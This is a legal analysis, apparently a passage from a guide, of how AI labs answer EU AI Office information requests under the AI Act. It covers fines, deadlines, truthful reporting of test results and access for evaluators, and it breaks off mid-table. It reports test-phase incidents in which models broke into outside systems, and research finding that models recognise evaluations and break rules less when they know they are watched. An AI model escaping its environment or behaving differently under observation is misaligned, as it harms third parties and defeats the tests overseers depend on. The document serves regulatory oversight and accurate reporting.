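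When the Office issues a decision, Article 75a requires it to warn of the fines for false information under Article 99(5), but not of the heavier fines for refusing to answer. A manager who relied only on this warning might think that refusal carried the lower maximum or no fine at all. The Office should mention both maximum fines.

A company that does not want to answer a simple request has nothing to gain from lying, because it cannot be fined for staying silent.

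### Daily payments for AI systems

The Office can impose daily payments to make a company answer a decision, submit to an inspection, correct a problem or keep a binding promise. The list of purposes for these payments does not expressly include enforcing orders to give access to a system or retain documents. The Office could argue that a company that ignores such an order is refusing to submit to an investigation, which is on the list.

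On the natural reading of Article 75c, the cap for the example lab is about €2.7 million a day, and payments at that rate would reach 3% of annual turnover after 219 days. The awkward wording could also be read as 5% of annual turnover for each day. The lab would then owe €1 billion a day, which would add up to a year's sales in twenty days. A court is very unlikely to accept this second reading, because the payments must be proportionate.

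The Office can also recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement in cases of non-compliance, including staff and technical resources. Rijo reports that on 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules on access to the evidence and limitation periods for these cases, and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

### AI systems under national authorities

National authorities supervise the remaining AI systems. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), they can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, and a separate authority may supervise high-risk systems for banks or law enforcement. If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on the example lab's model, one of these authorities will normally supervise the start-up.

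Article 99(5) caps the fine for supplying false information in reply to a request at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. It covers answers to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. It does not cover failing to reply, because a company that does so has not supplied any information.

A refusal may still lead to a fine under another provision. Article 16 requires the provider of a high-risk system to show that the system complies with the Act if a national authority asks and gives reasons. A breach of Article 16 carries the 3% ceiling, so once the high-risk rules apply, a provider may again be fined more for refusing than for lying. For other systems, the penalty for refusing depends largely on national law. The Omnibus requires member states to provide penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, but these may be warnings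 or other measures that cost the company nothing.

### One product under two sets of rules

The example lab's chatbot consists of a model and the software around it, so the lab can face fines under both Article 101 and Article 75c. The European Commission handles complaints about models and complaints about AI systems through separate channels.

Suppose the Office asks a lab for the results of the tests in which the model helped with a cyberattack, and the lab leaves out the bad trials. The maximum fine is €600 million if the Office asked under Article 91, but €200 million if it asked by decision under Article 75a because it wanted to know whether the chatbot is safe.

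The Office therefore has a reason to prefer Article 91 when it fears a false answer, and Article 75a when it fears delay or wants to inspect. Article 91 may give the Office considerable freedom, because it allows requests for information needed to assess the provider's compliance "with this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act. The lab could reply that Article 91 belongs to a part of the Act on model providers, and that the Office should not use it to avoid the limits in Article 75a. The Office would have a stronger case if it explained why it needed the information to assess the model.

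If the lab sent the same incomplete results in reply to both requests, the Office might try to impose both fines. The lab would invoke the EU's ban on punishing anyone twice for the same offence. Its case would be strong if both fines concerned the same omission, but weaker if it had hidden test results about the model and separately defied an inspection about the chatbot.

A national authority's investigation can also involve the lab. For example, an authority investigating a bank's tool for assessing loan applicants can ask the Office for information about the lab's model. If the Office then questions the lab, the lab risks the fines in Article 101, even though the inquiry began with another company's product.

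## Answering a request for information

Before the Commission sends a request under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office may invite the model's provider to a structured dialogue. The provider has no right to a dialogue, so the example lab could not object if the Office skipped it.

In a dialogue, the lab can explain which test records it holds, and the Office can then ask for those records instead of every document about safety. The lab may also avoid a formal request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the first requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months.

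A company that cooperates informally can still receive a request for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about incidents that summer. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests.

A request for information or an invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can fine the conduct it is investigating.

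### What the request must contain

A request under Article 91 must:

- state its legal basis;
- state its purpose;
- specify the information that the Commission wants;
- set a period for supplying it;
- indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

In a request to the example lab, the Commission might cite Article 91 and explain that it is checking whether the lab evaluated its model as Article 55 requires. It might then ask for the results of every pre-release cyberattack test, give the lab three weeks to reply and warn of a fine of up to 3% of turnover. The stated purpose deserves the closest reading, because the lab will need it to judge whether each question is justified.

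The Act does not specify what happens if the letter lacks one of these elements. A lab that notices a gap should point it out in writing immediately. The defect might be a ground for refusing the request, but it would be unwise to wait until the Commission proposes a fine before raising it.

### The test of necessity

The Commission can ask for the documentation that a provider draws up under Articles 53 and 55, and for additional information that is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". On the natural reading, only the additional information has to be necessary. The example lab therefore cannot argue that the Office does not need its test documentation, but it could argue that the Office does not need its engineers' private messages about the tests.

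The European Commission can request information without first suspecting a breach. Its implementing regulation lets it use its investigative powers before it opens a fining case, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the first requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

The EU courts have had little chance to rule on how strict the necessity test is, since the first requests are only months old. The lab would have good grounds to object to a question unrelated to any duty in the Act, such as one about its office rent, but weak grounds if the answer would merely be embarrassing. The engineers' messages fall between these two cases. They may show whether the lab knew about the bad trials before launch, but a demand for every message over three years would be hard to justify if the Office only wanted to know how the lab ran the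 tests.

The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, one third of the panel's members (20 of the 60 experts) must authorise this, a lower threshold than the simple majority needed to issue an alert about a dangerous model. The panel must substantiate its case, and the Commission may send the request only if access to the information is "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's work. This is also a request under Article 91, so the provider faces the same fines for not complying.

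### Who must answer

The provider or its EU representative must supply the information. If the provider is a company, the people authorised to represent it by law or by its own statutes act for it. An engineer who ran the tests can draft the answer but normally cannot send it in the company's name.

Authorised lawyers may also send the answer, but under Article 91 their clients remain "fully responsible" if it is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. If the example lab gave its outside lawyers all the results and they left out the spreadsheet of bad trials by mistake, the Commission would pursue the lab. The lab could argue that it was not negligent itself, but the rule makes this difficult to argue. The lab's best protection is to have someone who knows the tests check the final package.

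If the Commission writes to the representative of a provider outside the EU, the period for answering may start when the representative receives the letter, even if the letter takes a week to reach the right person at the provider.

### Deadlines and extensions

Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation sets a minimum period for answering a request, whereas a company has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings. When the Commission sets a deadline, it must consider the relevant facts and interests, including the company's right to be heard and the need for a quick investigation.

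The period starts on the working day after the event that triggers it. If a lab receives a request on a Friday and has ten days to answer, Monday is day one. Weekends then count under the EU's general rules on time limits, so day ten is the Wednesday of the week after that Monday.

The Commission may extend the deadline if the company asks before it expires and gives reasons. It considers whether the company has substantiated the request and whether a delay would harm the investigation. It will probably refuse a company that says only that it is busy. The company would have a better chance if it explained that its logs are in an archive that takes twelve days to restore, sent the summary results on time and proposed a date for the rest. The regulation does not suspend the deadline while the Commission considers the request, so the company should ask early and keep preparing its answer.

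### Signatures and files that do not count as received

The company must send its documents digitally with at least one qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The signatory needs a certificate from an approved supplier and may not be able to get one on the afternoon of the deadline.

A document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. If the lab uploads its answer on the evening of the deadline and the Commission acknowledges it the next morning, the answer is late under the wording of the regulation. A fine for this would be harsh, and the Commission might struggle to prove negligence, but the lab can avoid the dispute by sending its answer a few days early.

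Some documents count as never received, even if they arrive on time. This happens if:

- the document, or part of it, does not work;
- it contains viruses, malware or other threats;
- the Commission cannot verify its electronic signature.

The rule on malware could cause problems for an honest AI lab. In the example lab's bad trials, the model helped with a cyberattack, so the complete records may include working attack code. The Commission's systems may reject the file if the lab attaches that code to its answer, but the answer is incomplete if the lab removes the code without saying so. The lab should ask the Office beforehand how to deliver the code safely and state in its answer what it has held back for separate delivery.

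The Commission must tell the sender about any of these problems without undue delay and allow a reasonable time to fix them. The regulation does not specify whether a corrected file counts as sent on the original date. A company that sent its answer early and fixed the fault promptly would have a strong case against a fine.

If digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, the company may send the documents by registered mail, or deliver them by hand if that fails too. For continuous information, such as a live feed of monitoring data, the Commission sets the method and duration and may invite the company to suggest another method.

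The rules on time limits expressly apply to the whole AI Act. The scope of the rules on transmission of documents is less clear, because the regulation's opening article describes its subject as evaluations and fining cases. A lab might therefore argue that the transmission rules do not cover a request the Commission sends before opening a case. But those rules refer generally to documents sent "to and from the Commission", so it would be safer to follow them.

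### The first requests

Virkkunen disclosed the first requests in the Euractiv interview on 26 August 2026, two days after the Office sent them. A Commission spokesman said the same day that the more than 30 recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak. The Commission spoke about the requests again on 1 September but still did not name the companies, AFP reported.

The requests covered two subjects: safety and security, and copyright and transparency. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes this description to the spokesman Thomas Regnier, citing Agence Europe. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions and, separately, that some developers of the most advanced models received requests. This suggests that fewer companies had to answer the security questions, although the Commission has not published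 a breakdown.

In the interview, Virkkunen said that the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

In October she told the Scientific Panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape, Constantin reports. Mätzler likewise writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

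The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Slow informal answers therefore had a consequence, even though the Commission could not fine anyone for them.

Neither AFP nor Euractiv gives the deadlines for answering. In September the Commission had not yet revealed whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, but Euronews reported on 14 October that both had received requests. Cornelißen notes that the requests went mainly to companies without an existing informal dialogue.

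In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur on the questions, which covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Formal cases may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

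### Whether a company can ignore a "simple request"

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Under other EU laws, and under the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, a company does not have to answer such a request.

In March 2024 the European Commission sent Microsoft a first request under the Digital Services Act for information about generative AI in Bing. Microsoft's response left out certain internal documents and data, so in May the Commission demanded them in a legally binding request with a ten-day deadline. It warned of fines and daily payments if Microsoft missed the deadline, according to the Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024).

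Article 91 does not provide for these two stages. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 penalises failure to comply. On this reading, the August letters were binding whatever their title, because the Office cannot remove a legal duty by renaming a letter. The legislators could also have added simple requests to Article 91 in July 2026, when they introduced them for AI systems, but did not.

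Virkkunen has taken the same view of requests in general. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, she wrote that once the Office's powers took effect in August, requests for information "will become mandatory", Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

There is still a respectable case that a company could leave the August letters unanswered without risking a fine. The Office chose a phrase with a settled meaning in EU law, and a company could reasonably believe that the Office meant it. The only fines that Article 91 requires a request to mention are those for false information, and simple requests elsewhere carry the same warning. Euractiv also reports, without giving a source, that companies must answer but risk a fine for silence only after the Commission has followed up with a new request.

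The first reading is better because the text of the Act is clear. Euractiv may well be right about how the Commission plans to behave, since a cautious regulator would send a second, plainer letter before fining anyone. But a company that relied on the title would be depending on the Commission's restraint. Its best defence would be that it misunderstood in good faith and was not negligent, and it would lose that defence if the letter said that an answer was compulsory.

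The title could also weaken the Commission's position in court. In general, a company can challenge an EU act directly only if the act has binding legal effects. If the Commission argued that a simple request is too informal to challenge, it would have a harder time fining a company for ignoring one. The Commission could end the uncertainty by changing the title.

### Questions about models still in testing

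In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security testing. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests. The incidents happened before the companies had placed these models on the EU market, so the AI Act may not cover them (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

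The argument that the Act does not apply rests on Article 2, which in Osborne Clarke's copy of the text covers providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before that point. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service.

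An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Hugging Face incident had affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but it is weak evidence that the Commission has it. Article 2 applies when a company places a model on the market, and a company does not supply its model to anyone when the model breaks into someone else's server. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. However, *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, a HealthManagement article, describes these as temporary tests outside the laboratory with human participants and prior approval. An unplanned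 escape does not fit that description well.

In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission also argues more broadly that the duty to manage systemic risk applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This argument works well for a model that the company later releases, since the documentation must cover how the company trained and tested it, but less well for a model that never leaves the laboratory except by accident. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing.

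A company can be required to answer questions about an incident even if the incident broke no rules. Article 91 covers information needed to assess the provider's compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market. If a lab could not contain one model, the Office has good reason to ask whether the lab protects its released models properly and has assessed the risk of losing control of them. Most of the reported questions are therefore probably valid even if Scannell is right about the Act's scope.

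The companies' strongest objection would be to a question about an unreleased model with no stated connection to a released one. Article 91 refers to the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so they could ask the Office which model it means. A developer with no model on the EU market would have an even stronger case, because the Act may not apply to it at all.

The official's theory requires an effect on the EU market, so the November question about where the incidents affected the EU may be decisive. The question is also awkward for the companies, because a full answer could help the Commission establish that the Act applies.

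### Choosing how to respond

A lab that doubts whether it has to answer has four main choices:

| Response | Risk of a fine for obstruction | Main cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | Low if the answer is accurate | The Office gets sensitive documents and perhaps evidence of a breach |
| Answer in full under reservation | Equally low | The same, but the lab preserves its legal objection |
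| Ask for a narrower request | Low if the lab asks early and sends the undisputed part on time | Time spent negotiating |
| Refuse and litigate | High if the objection fails | Legal fees, and a fine of up to €600 million for the example lab |

Answering in full is the obvious choice for routine requests, such as one for test results the example lab must keep on file anyway.

A lab that answers under reservation sends everything the Commission requested but states in writing that it does not accept a particular claim, such as that the Act covers models in testing. The AI Act neither provides for this nor forbids it. The lab avoids a fine for not replying and prevents the Commission from treating its answer as agreement with that claim. But the Commission still sees the documents, so a reservation is of little use if the lab's concern is secrecy. A reservation also does not excuse an incomplete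 answer.

A lab that accepts the Office's purpose but finds its questions too broad can ask it to narrow the request. If the Office asks for all communications about safety, the lab could offer the messages of the twelve people who ran the cyberattack tests. The lab can also ask for clarification. For example, it can't reliably say how many "incidents" occurred until both sides agree whether a blocked escape attempt counts. Asking doesn't pause the original deadline, so the lab should request an extension at the same time and get any agreed change in writing.

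Refusal makes sense only when disclosure would do serious harm and the lab has a strong legal ground. Suppose the lab thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and expects a €150 million fine, a quarter of the maximum, if it loses. Refusal then has an expected cost of €45 million before legal fees. Even winning may achieve little, because the Commission could send a better-drafted request for the same documents.

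A lab that objects to a request may have to risk a fine before a court hears its argument. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Court of Justice review fines, but Article 91 does not mention any challenge to the request itself. Even if the lab can challenge the request directly, it must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the request. A lab that refuses should therefore tell the AI Office before the deadline exactly what it is withholding and why, and send everything else.

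## Making sure an answer is correct, complete and not misleading

The example lab can meet every deadline and still commit a procedural infringement if its answer is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading". The AI Act does not define these words, and no decision interprets them because the Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101. The best guide is EU competition law, under which the Commission has punished false answers for decades. For example, companies that want to merge must give the Commission accurate information about their businesses, or it can fine them up to 1% of turnover.

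### The three faults

Information is incorrect if it does not reflect reality. If the example lab's model gave real help with a cyberattack in 12 of 200 trials and the lab reports 2, its answer is incorrect.

Information is incomplete if it leaves out something the question asked for. If the Office asks for every pre-release cyberattack test and the lab sends four of its five, the answer is incomplete, even if the fifth test went well.

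Information is misleading if it creates a false impression, even when each statement in it is true. Suppose the lab correctly reports that the model gave no real help in 100 trials, but does not mention that the testers had switched on a filter that customers can switch off. The Office would reasonably conclude that customers cannot get such help.

The definitions of incorrect and misleading information come from the European Commission's *Case M.8181 MERCK / SIGMA-ALDRICH (Art. 14(1) proc.)* (2021), a decision against the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich. To judge whether an answer is misleading, the Commission considers the exact question, the wording of the answer and the circumstances. It cites an earlier case in which BP described a competitor, Asahi, without mentioning their cooperation agreement. The omission was misleading because it made Asahi look independent of BP. A lab would make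 the same mistake if it called a testing company "external" without mentioning that it owned a third of that company.

In merger law, an omission is an infringement only if the Commission shows that it made the answer misleading. The AI Act lists "incomplete" as a separate fault, so the example lab could not defend an omission by showing that it misled nobody.

Read literally, this rule would make every forgotten attachment an infringement. In merger law, the EU courts require an error to be material, meaning that it could significantly affect the Commission's assessment, and the lab could argue that the same test applies here. But the lab should not use that test to decide what to send, because the Commission held in a case about Deutsche Post that companies may not select facts according to their own view of what matters.

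### Intent and negligence

A lab acts intentionally if it knows that its answer is wrong and sends it anyway. It acts negligently if it does not know but would have found out by taking proper care. In the Sigma-Aldrich case, the European Commission applied the same test to both, which was whether the company "cannot be unaware" of the nature of its conduct. The company does not have to know that it is breaking the law. The Commission does not have to prove a plan to deceive, although such a plan makes the infringement more serious. Intent matters more in the United States, where knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime.

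The standard of care is high, and a company must consider all the information available to it and explain the legal requirements to everyone who works on the answer. If it is unsure what a question covers, it should ask. It cannot use bad legal advice as an excuse. A lab with a large legal department will find it harder than a start-up to claim confusion, because a company's experience counts against it.

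In 2025 the Commission also required "utmost care" outside mergers, from the artificial turf maker Eurofield, in a cartel investigation that had no merger deadline. The example lab might still argue that this standard is suited to mergers, where the Commission has only weeks to decide and must trust what companies tell it. That argument has some force, because the Commission relies on those deadlines when it explains what counts as misleading. But the Commission also justifies strictness by pointing out that research projects are secret and usually only the company can reveal them, which is equally true of a lab's internal tests.

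### Four companies that gave bad answers

The Facebook case is the closest parallel to a lab claiming that its model cannot do something. When Facebook sought approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it would be unable to match the two services' user accounts reliably and automatically. It repeated this in reply to a request for information. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities.

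According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), matching Facebook and WhatsApp users' accounts was already technically possible in 2014, and Facebook staff knew it. The Commission found that Facebook had been at least negligent and had committed two infringements, one in the original merger notification form and one in its reply to a request for information. The false statements did not affect the merger's approval, because the Commission had also considered what would happen if matching were possible.

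Facebook's fine was about half the maximum, as Tripoteau notes in *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*. The Commission reduced the amount because Facebook admitted the infringement and waived its rights to see the file and have a hearing.

General Electric (GE) gave a false answer about an unfinished product when it sought approval in January 2017 to buy LM Wind Power, which makes wind turbine blades. It said it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. The European Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019) records that GE had offered customers a 12-megawatt turbine in writing weeks earlier. GE also told the Commission repeatedly that its management had rejected the project in September 2016. Management had rejected the first business case, but work had continued on an unchanged schedule.

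The Commission discovered the truth when a customer wrote to it, unprompted, praising GE's plans. It found GE negligent and fined it €52 million, about 0.05% of turnover. In setting the amount, it considered GE's arguments about the value of the deal and the size of the wind business compared with the whole group. It gave GE no credit for admitting the error, apologising or quickly submitting a corrected notification.

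Sigma-Aldrich misled the Commission by quietly narrowing the meaning of "research". In 2015 the German company Merck was buying Sigma-Aldrich and had offered to sell part of its laboratory chemicals business to win approval. The Commission asked whether Sigma-Aldrich had any research agreements with other companies related to those chemicals. Sigma-Aldrich had one for iCap, an "intelligent" bottle cap, and identified the project as relevant in less than two hours, but decided not to mention it. An employee later wrote that they had kept research out of the negotiations "by always referring to product R&D", which excluded iCap because it was packaging.

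A third party's complaint alerted the European Commission to iCap, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2021). Sigma-Aldrich argued that it had acted in good faith, and it and Merck submitted statements from 63 witnesses. The Commission gave more weight to emails from 2015 and found that Sigma-Aldrich had acted intentionally. In *Nothing but the truth*, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright counts three infringements and notes that the Commission dropped its allegations against Merck.

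The European Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million, according to *Commission fines Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for providing misleading information*. Sigma-Aldrich had argued that the fine should reflect iCap's negligible value. The Commission replied that the value was not negligible and that it would have required the company to sell iCap along with the chemicals business. Sigma-Aldrich had also asked for a lower percentage than the 0.22% used for Facebook (presumably for each of Facebook's two infringements) and the 0.05% used for GE. The Commission answered that its earlier fines do not bind it.

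Eurofield was at fault because its answers were incomplete. In June 2023 the Commission inspected several makers of artificial turf and sent Eurofield a simple request for information. The reply did not match documents from the inspections, so in October the Commission told Eurofield about its concerns and demanded the information by decision. Eurofield still left documents out. After the Commission opened a case about the omission, Eurofield and its former parent, Unanime Sport, admitted liability and handed over the missing documents, along with information the Commission had not known was missing.

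The Commission found that Eurofield had been at least negligent, because the company could have asked what the request covered. The Commission set the fine at 0.3% of the two companies' turnover and deducted 30% for cooperation, which left about €172,000, according to its press release (reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission fines Eurofield SAS and Unanime Sport SAS for providing incomplete information*).

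The law firm Bird & Bird infers in *Avoiding Risks When Responding to Competition Authority Information Requests* that the Commission will generally give companies a second chance after a poor reply to a simple request. The AI Act does not require the Commission to do this, so a model provider cannot count on it.

In three of these cases, the European Commission learned the truth from a public announcement, a customer or a complaint. A lab's false answer could come to light in more ways, because outside researchers test released models and labs publish research about their own. Requests restart the five-year period for fines, so the Commission may have up to ten years to impose one, not counting time in court.

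### Correcting an answer

In merger cases, the Commission treats the infringement as complete as soon as the company sends the wrong information. GE had therefore still committed an infringement, even though it sent an accurate second notification a month after the first. The same reasoning probably applies to the AI Act, because Article 101 penalises a provider that has "supplied" false information.

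A correction can still reduce the fine, because it limits how long the Office relies on the wrong information and helps to show that the mistake was honest. But a late correction may not. Sigma-Aldrich did not license iCap to the buyer of the chemicals business until three months after it learned of the European Commission's investigation, and the Commission gave it no credit.

Facebook and Eurofield had their fines reduced for admitting liability and speeding up the fining case. GE admitted errors but contested the case, and received no reduction. None of the four companies made a full correction before the Commission found the problem, so nobody knows how much a prompt, voluntary correction would reduce a fine. It should reduce the fine more than an admission made after the Commission finds the problem, because the Commission might never have discovered the mistake on its own.

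A partial correction is much less useful than a full one. On 20 January 2017, GE told the Commission that it had won French government funding to develop a larger turbine, but played down the project's progress. The customer's letter arrived later the same day.

The example lab should make any correction in writing. It should identify the statement it is replacing, give the correct information and explain how the mistake happened. It should also check whether it made the same mistake in other answers. Giving the correct information at a meeting or in an annex may not be enough. In earlier merger cases, the Commission held that neither cured a false statement in the main form.

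A later test may contradict an answer that was accurate when the lab sent it. The lab has not supplied false information in that case, provided it could not have known better at the time. Article 91 does not expressly require the lab to update its answer, but the lab must keep its technical documentation up to date and would commit an infringement if it knowingly repeated the old answer. The safest course is to tell the Office about the new result.

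### Reporting test results accurately

A correct test score can mislead the Office if the lab does not explain how it got the score. One common problem is that the score may come from a different version of the model than the one released. Labs test many versions during development and may continue training a model after the main tests. If the example lab tested a version in March and released a different one in May, it should identify the version it tested, describe what changed afterwards and state which safeguards were on during the tests, rather than write only that it "tested the model".

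The Office also needs to know how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous capability, which researchers call elicitation. Testers can often get more from a model by giving it better tools, training it not to refuse or simply trying again. Suppose that the model completes a certain attack in 2% of attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has this chance of at least one success:

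1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A lab that allowed its testers one attempt at each task could truthfully report a very low success rate. Without knowing the number of attempts, the Office might greatly underestimate the danger.

A run of failures also does not prove that a model is incapable. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The test supports the statement that the model failed 20 times, but not the claim that it cannot do the task. Facebook was fined for a similar claim about what it could not do.

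Testers may have good reasons to exclude some runs, such as a software crash, but exclusions can change the result. Suppose a lab runs 50 trials and excludes 10 as faulty. The model gave real help in 1 of the remaining 40 trials (2.5%) and in 4 of the excluded ones, so the rate across all 50 is 10%. The lab should report both figures, explain why it excluded the runs and state whether it chose the exclusion rule before seeing the results.

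Sometimes only one team knows about a bad result. Suppose the security team got the model to write working attack code but never told the lawyers, who then wrote that the lab had found no such behaviour. The answer is incorrect, and the lawyers' ignorance would not excuse the lab, which was probably negligent if nobody asked the security team.

The lab would have a better defence if an engineer had got the result while working alone and kept no record. The defence depends on whether a careful search would have found it. That search should include contractors who tested the model for the lab, since they may hold results that nobody at the lab has read.

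### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it detects the test. The lab's test records would then be accurate but misleading about how the model behaves in real use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The experiment showed that models can recognise tests, but not that they behave differently as a result.

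Later in 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, working with OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, found that models secretly broke rules less often when made more aware of being tested, and more often when made less aware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A developer of advanced models can therefore hardly argue that it had never heard of the problem.

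Suppose the example lab runs 100 trials and the model gives real help in 7. In 30 of the trials, the model's written reasoning mentions that it is probably being tested. All 7 failures occur in the other 70, a rate of 10%. The overall figure of 7% is correct, but it may understate the risk to the public. The comparison is not conclusive, because the model may have recognised the easier tasks more often, but the Office needs to know about it.

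The lab's liability depends on what it knew or should have known:

- If it had noticed the pattern and reported only the 7%, its answer would be misleading, and probably intentionally so.
- If it kept the model's reasoning but never searched it for signs of test recognition, it could still be negligent, especially if it claimed that the trials showed how the model would treat real users.
- If it searched carefully, found nothing and described its checks, it would probably not be negligent, even if somebody later proved that the model had recognised the tests.

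A model that recognises it is being tested does not always mention this in its reasoning, so finding no mention is only weak evidence that it did not recognise the test. The lab should report what it checked and not promise that the model will behave the same way outside the tests.

### A misleading answer and its correction

Suppose that the Office asks the example lab for the results of all its pre-release tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks, and for a description of how it ran them. An employee drafts this answer:

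> We tested the released model thoroughly before launch. In 120 trials, it never gave real help with a cyberattack. It will therefore not help customers carry out attacks.

The lab's records show five faults:

| Draft answer | What the records show | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the released model" | The lab trained the model further after its last test | Incorrect |
| "thoroughly" | In these trials, testers allowed only one attempt at each task | Misleading |
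| "In 120 trials, it never gave real help" | Testers excluded 12 trials because their software crashed. In 2 of them, the model had already given real help | Incorrect |
| No mention of other tests | The model gave real help in 5 of 80 earlier trials. The security team later got real help with 2 of 30 tasks, allowing up to 50 attempts at each | Incomplete |
| "It will therefore not help customers" | In 36 of the 108 completed trials, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was probably being tested | Misleading |

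A better answer would be:

> In March we ran 80 trials. The model gave real help with a cyberattack in 5 of them, and we then strengthened its safeguards. In May we ran 120 trials on the new version, allowing one attempt at each task. We excluded 12 trials because our software crashed, but the model had already given real help in 2 of them. It gave none in the other 108. In 36 of those 108, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, so the results may understate how often it would help a real user. Our security team separately gave the May version 30 tasks, allowing up to 50 attempts at each, and it gave real help with 2 of the tasks. We trained the model further before release and did not repeat these tests on the released version. We enclose the test instructions and the complete records of every trial, including those we excluded.

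The employee may have known only about the 120 trials in May. The lab would probably still be negligent if it sent the first draft, because the Office asked for all the tests and a message to the security team would have revealed the others.

In the corrected answer, the lab admits that it never tested the released version, which could be a substantive infringement of Article 55. The lab should test that version immediately and offer to send the results, but it should answer by the deadline even if they aren't ready.

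## Giving evaluators access to a model

In its corrected answer, the example lab admitted that it never tested the version of the model it released. The AI Office therefore has no test results to request for that version, but it can run its own tests if the lab gives its testers access to the model.

### When the Office can evaluate a model

The European Commission's text of Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model:

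- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks from a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, but it does not need the Board's consent.

A poor written answer can lead to an evaluation because it leaves the Office without enough information. This would happen if the lab sent success rates without saying which version it tested, or if the Office found that the lab had left out the bad trials. The lab could then face both a fine for the answer and an evaluation. But an evaluation is not a punishment, and an honest answer could also lead to one unless the lab quickly supplies the missing tests.

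If the Office seeks access because it has insufficient information, it must have asked for information first. That condition does not apply to a systemic-risk investigation, and the words "in particular" mean that the Office does not have to wait for an alert. In such an investigation, it could therefore demand access to the example lab's model without first requesting information. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a technology industry association's response to the draft rules, argued that access should always be a last resort, but Article 92 supports that only for ordinary compliance checks.

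The Office may also hold a structured dialogue about the lab's internal testing and safeguards before requesting access. It has begun preparing for evaluations and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

### What the access decision must specify

A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for failing to give access, so a lab that blocks an evaluation will find it hard to argue that it had no warning. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the request takes the form of a decision, which avoids the doubt about whether a company can ignore a "simple request".

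The decision must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It may set minimum speeds, such as how many requests the model must handle per minute. The regulation lists several kinds of access without defining them, but they probably mean roughly this:

| Kind of access | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send the model thousands of prompts automatically and read the answers |
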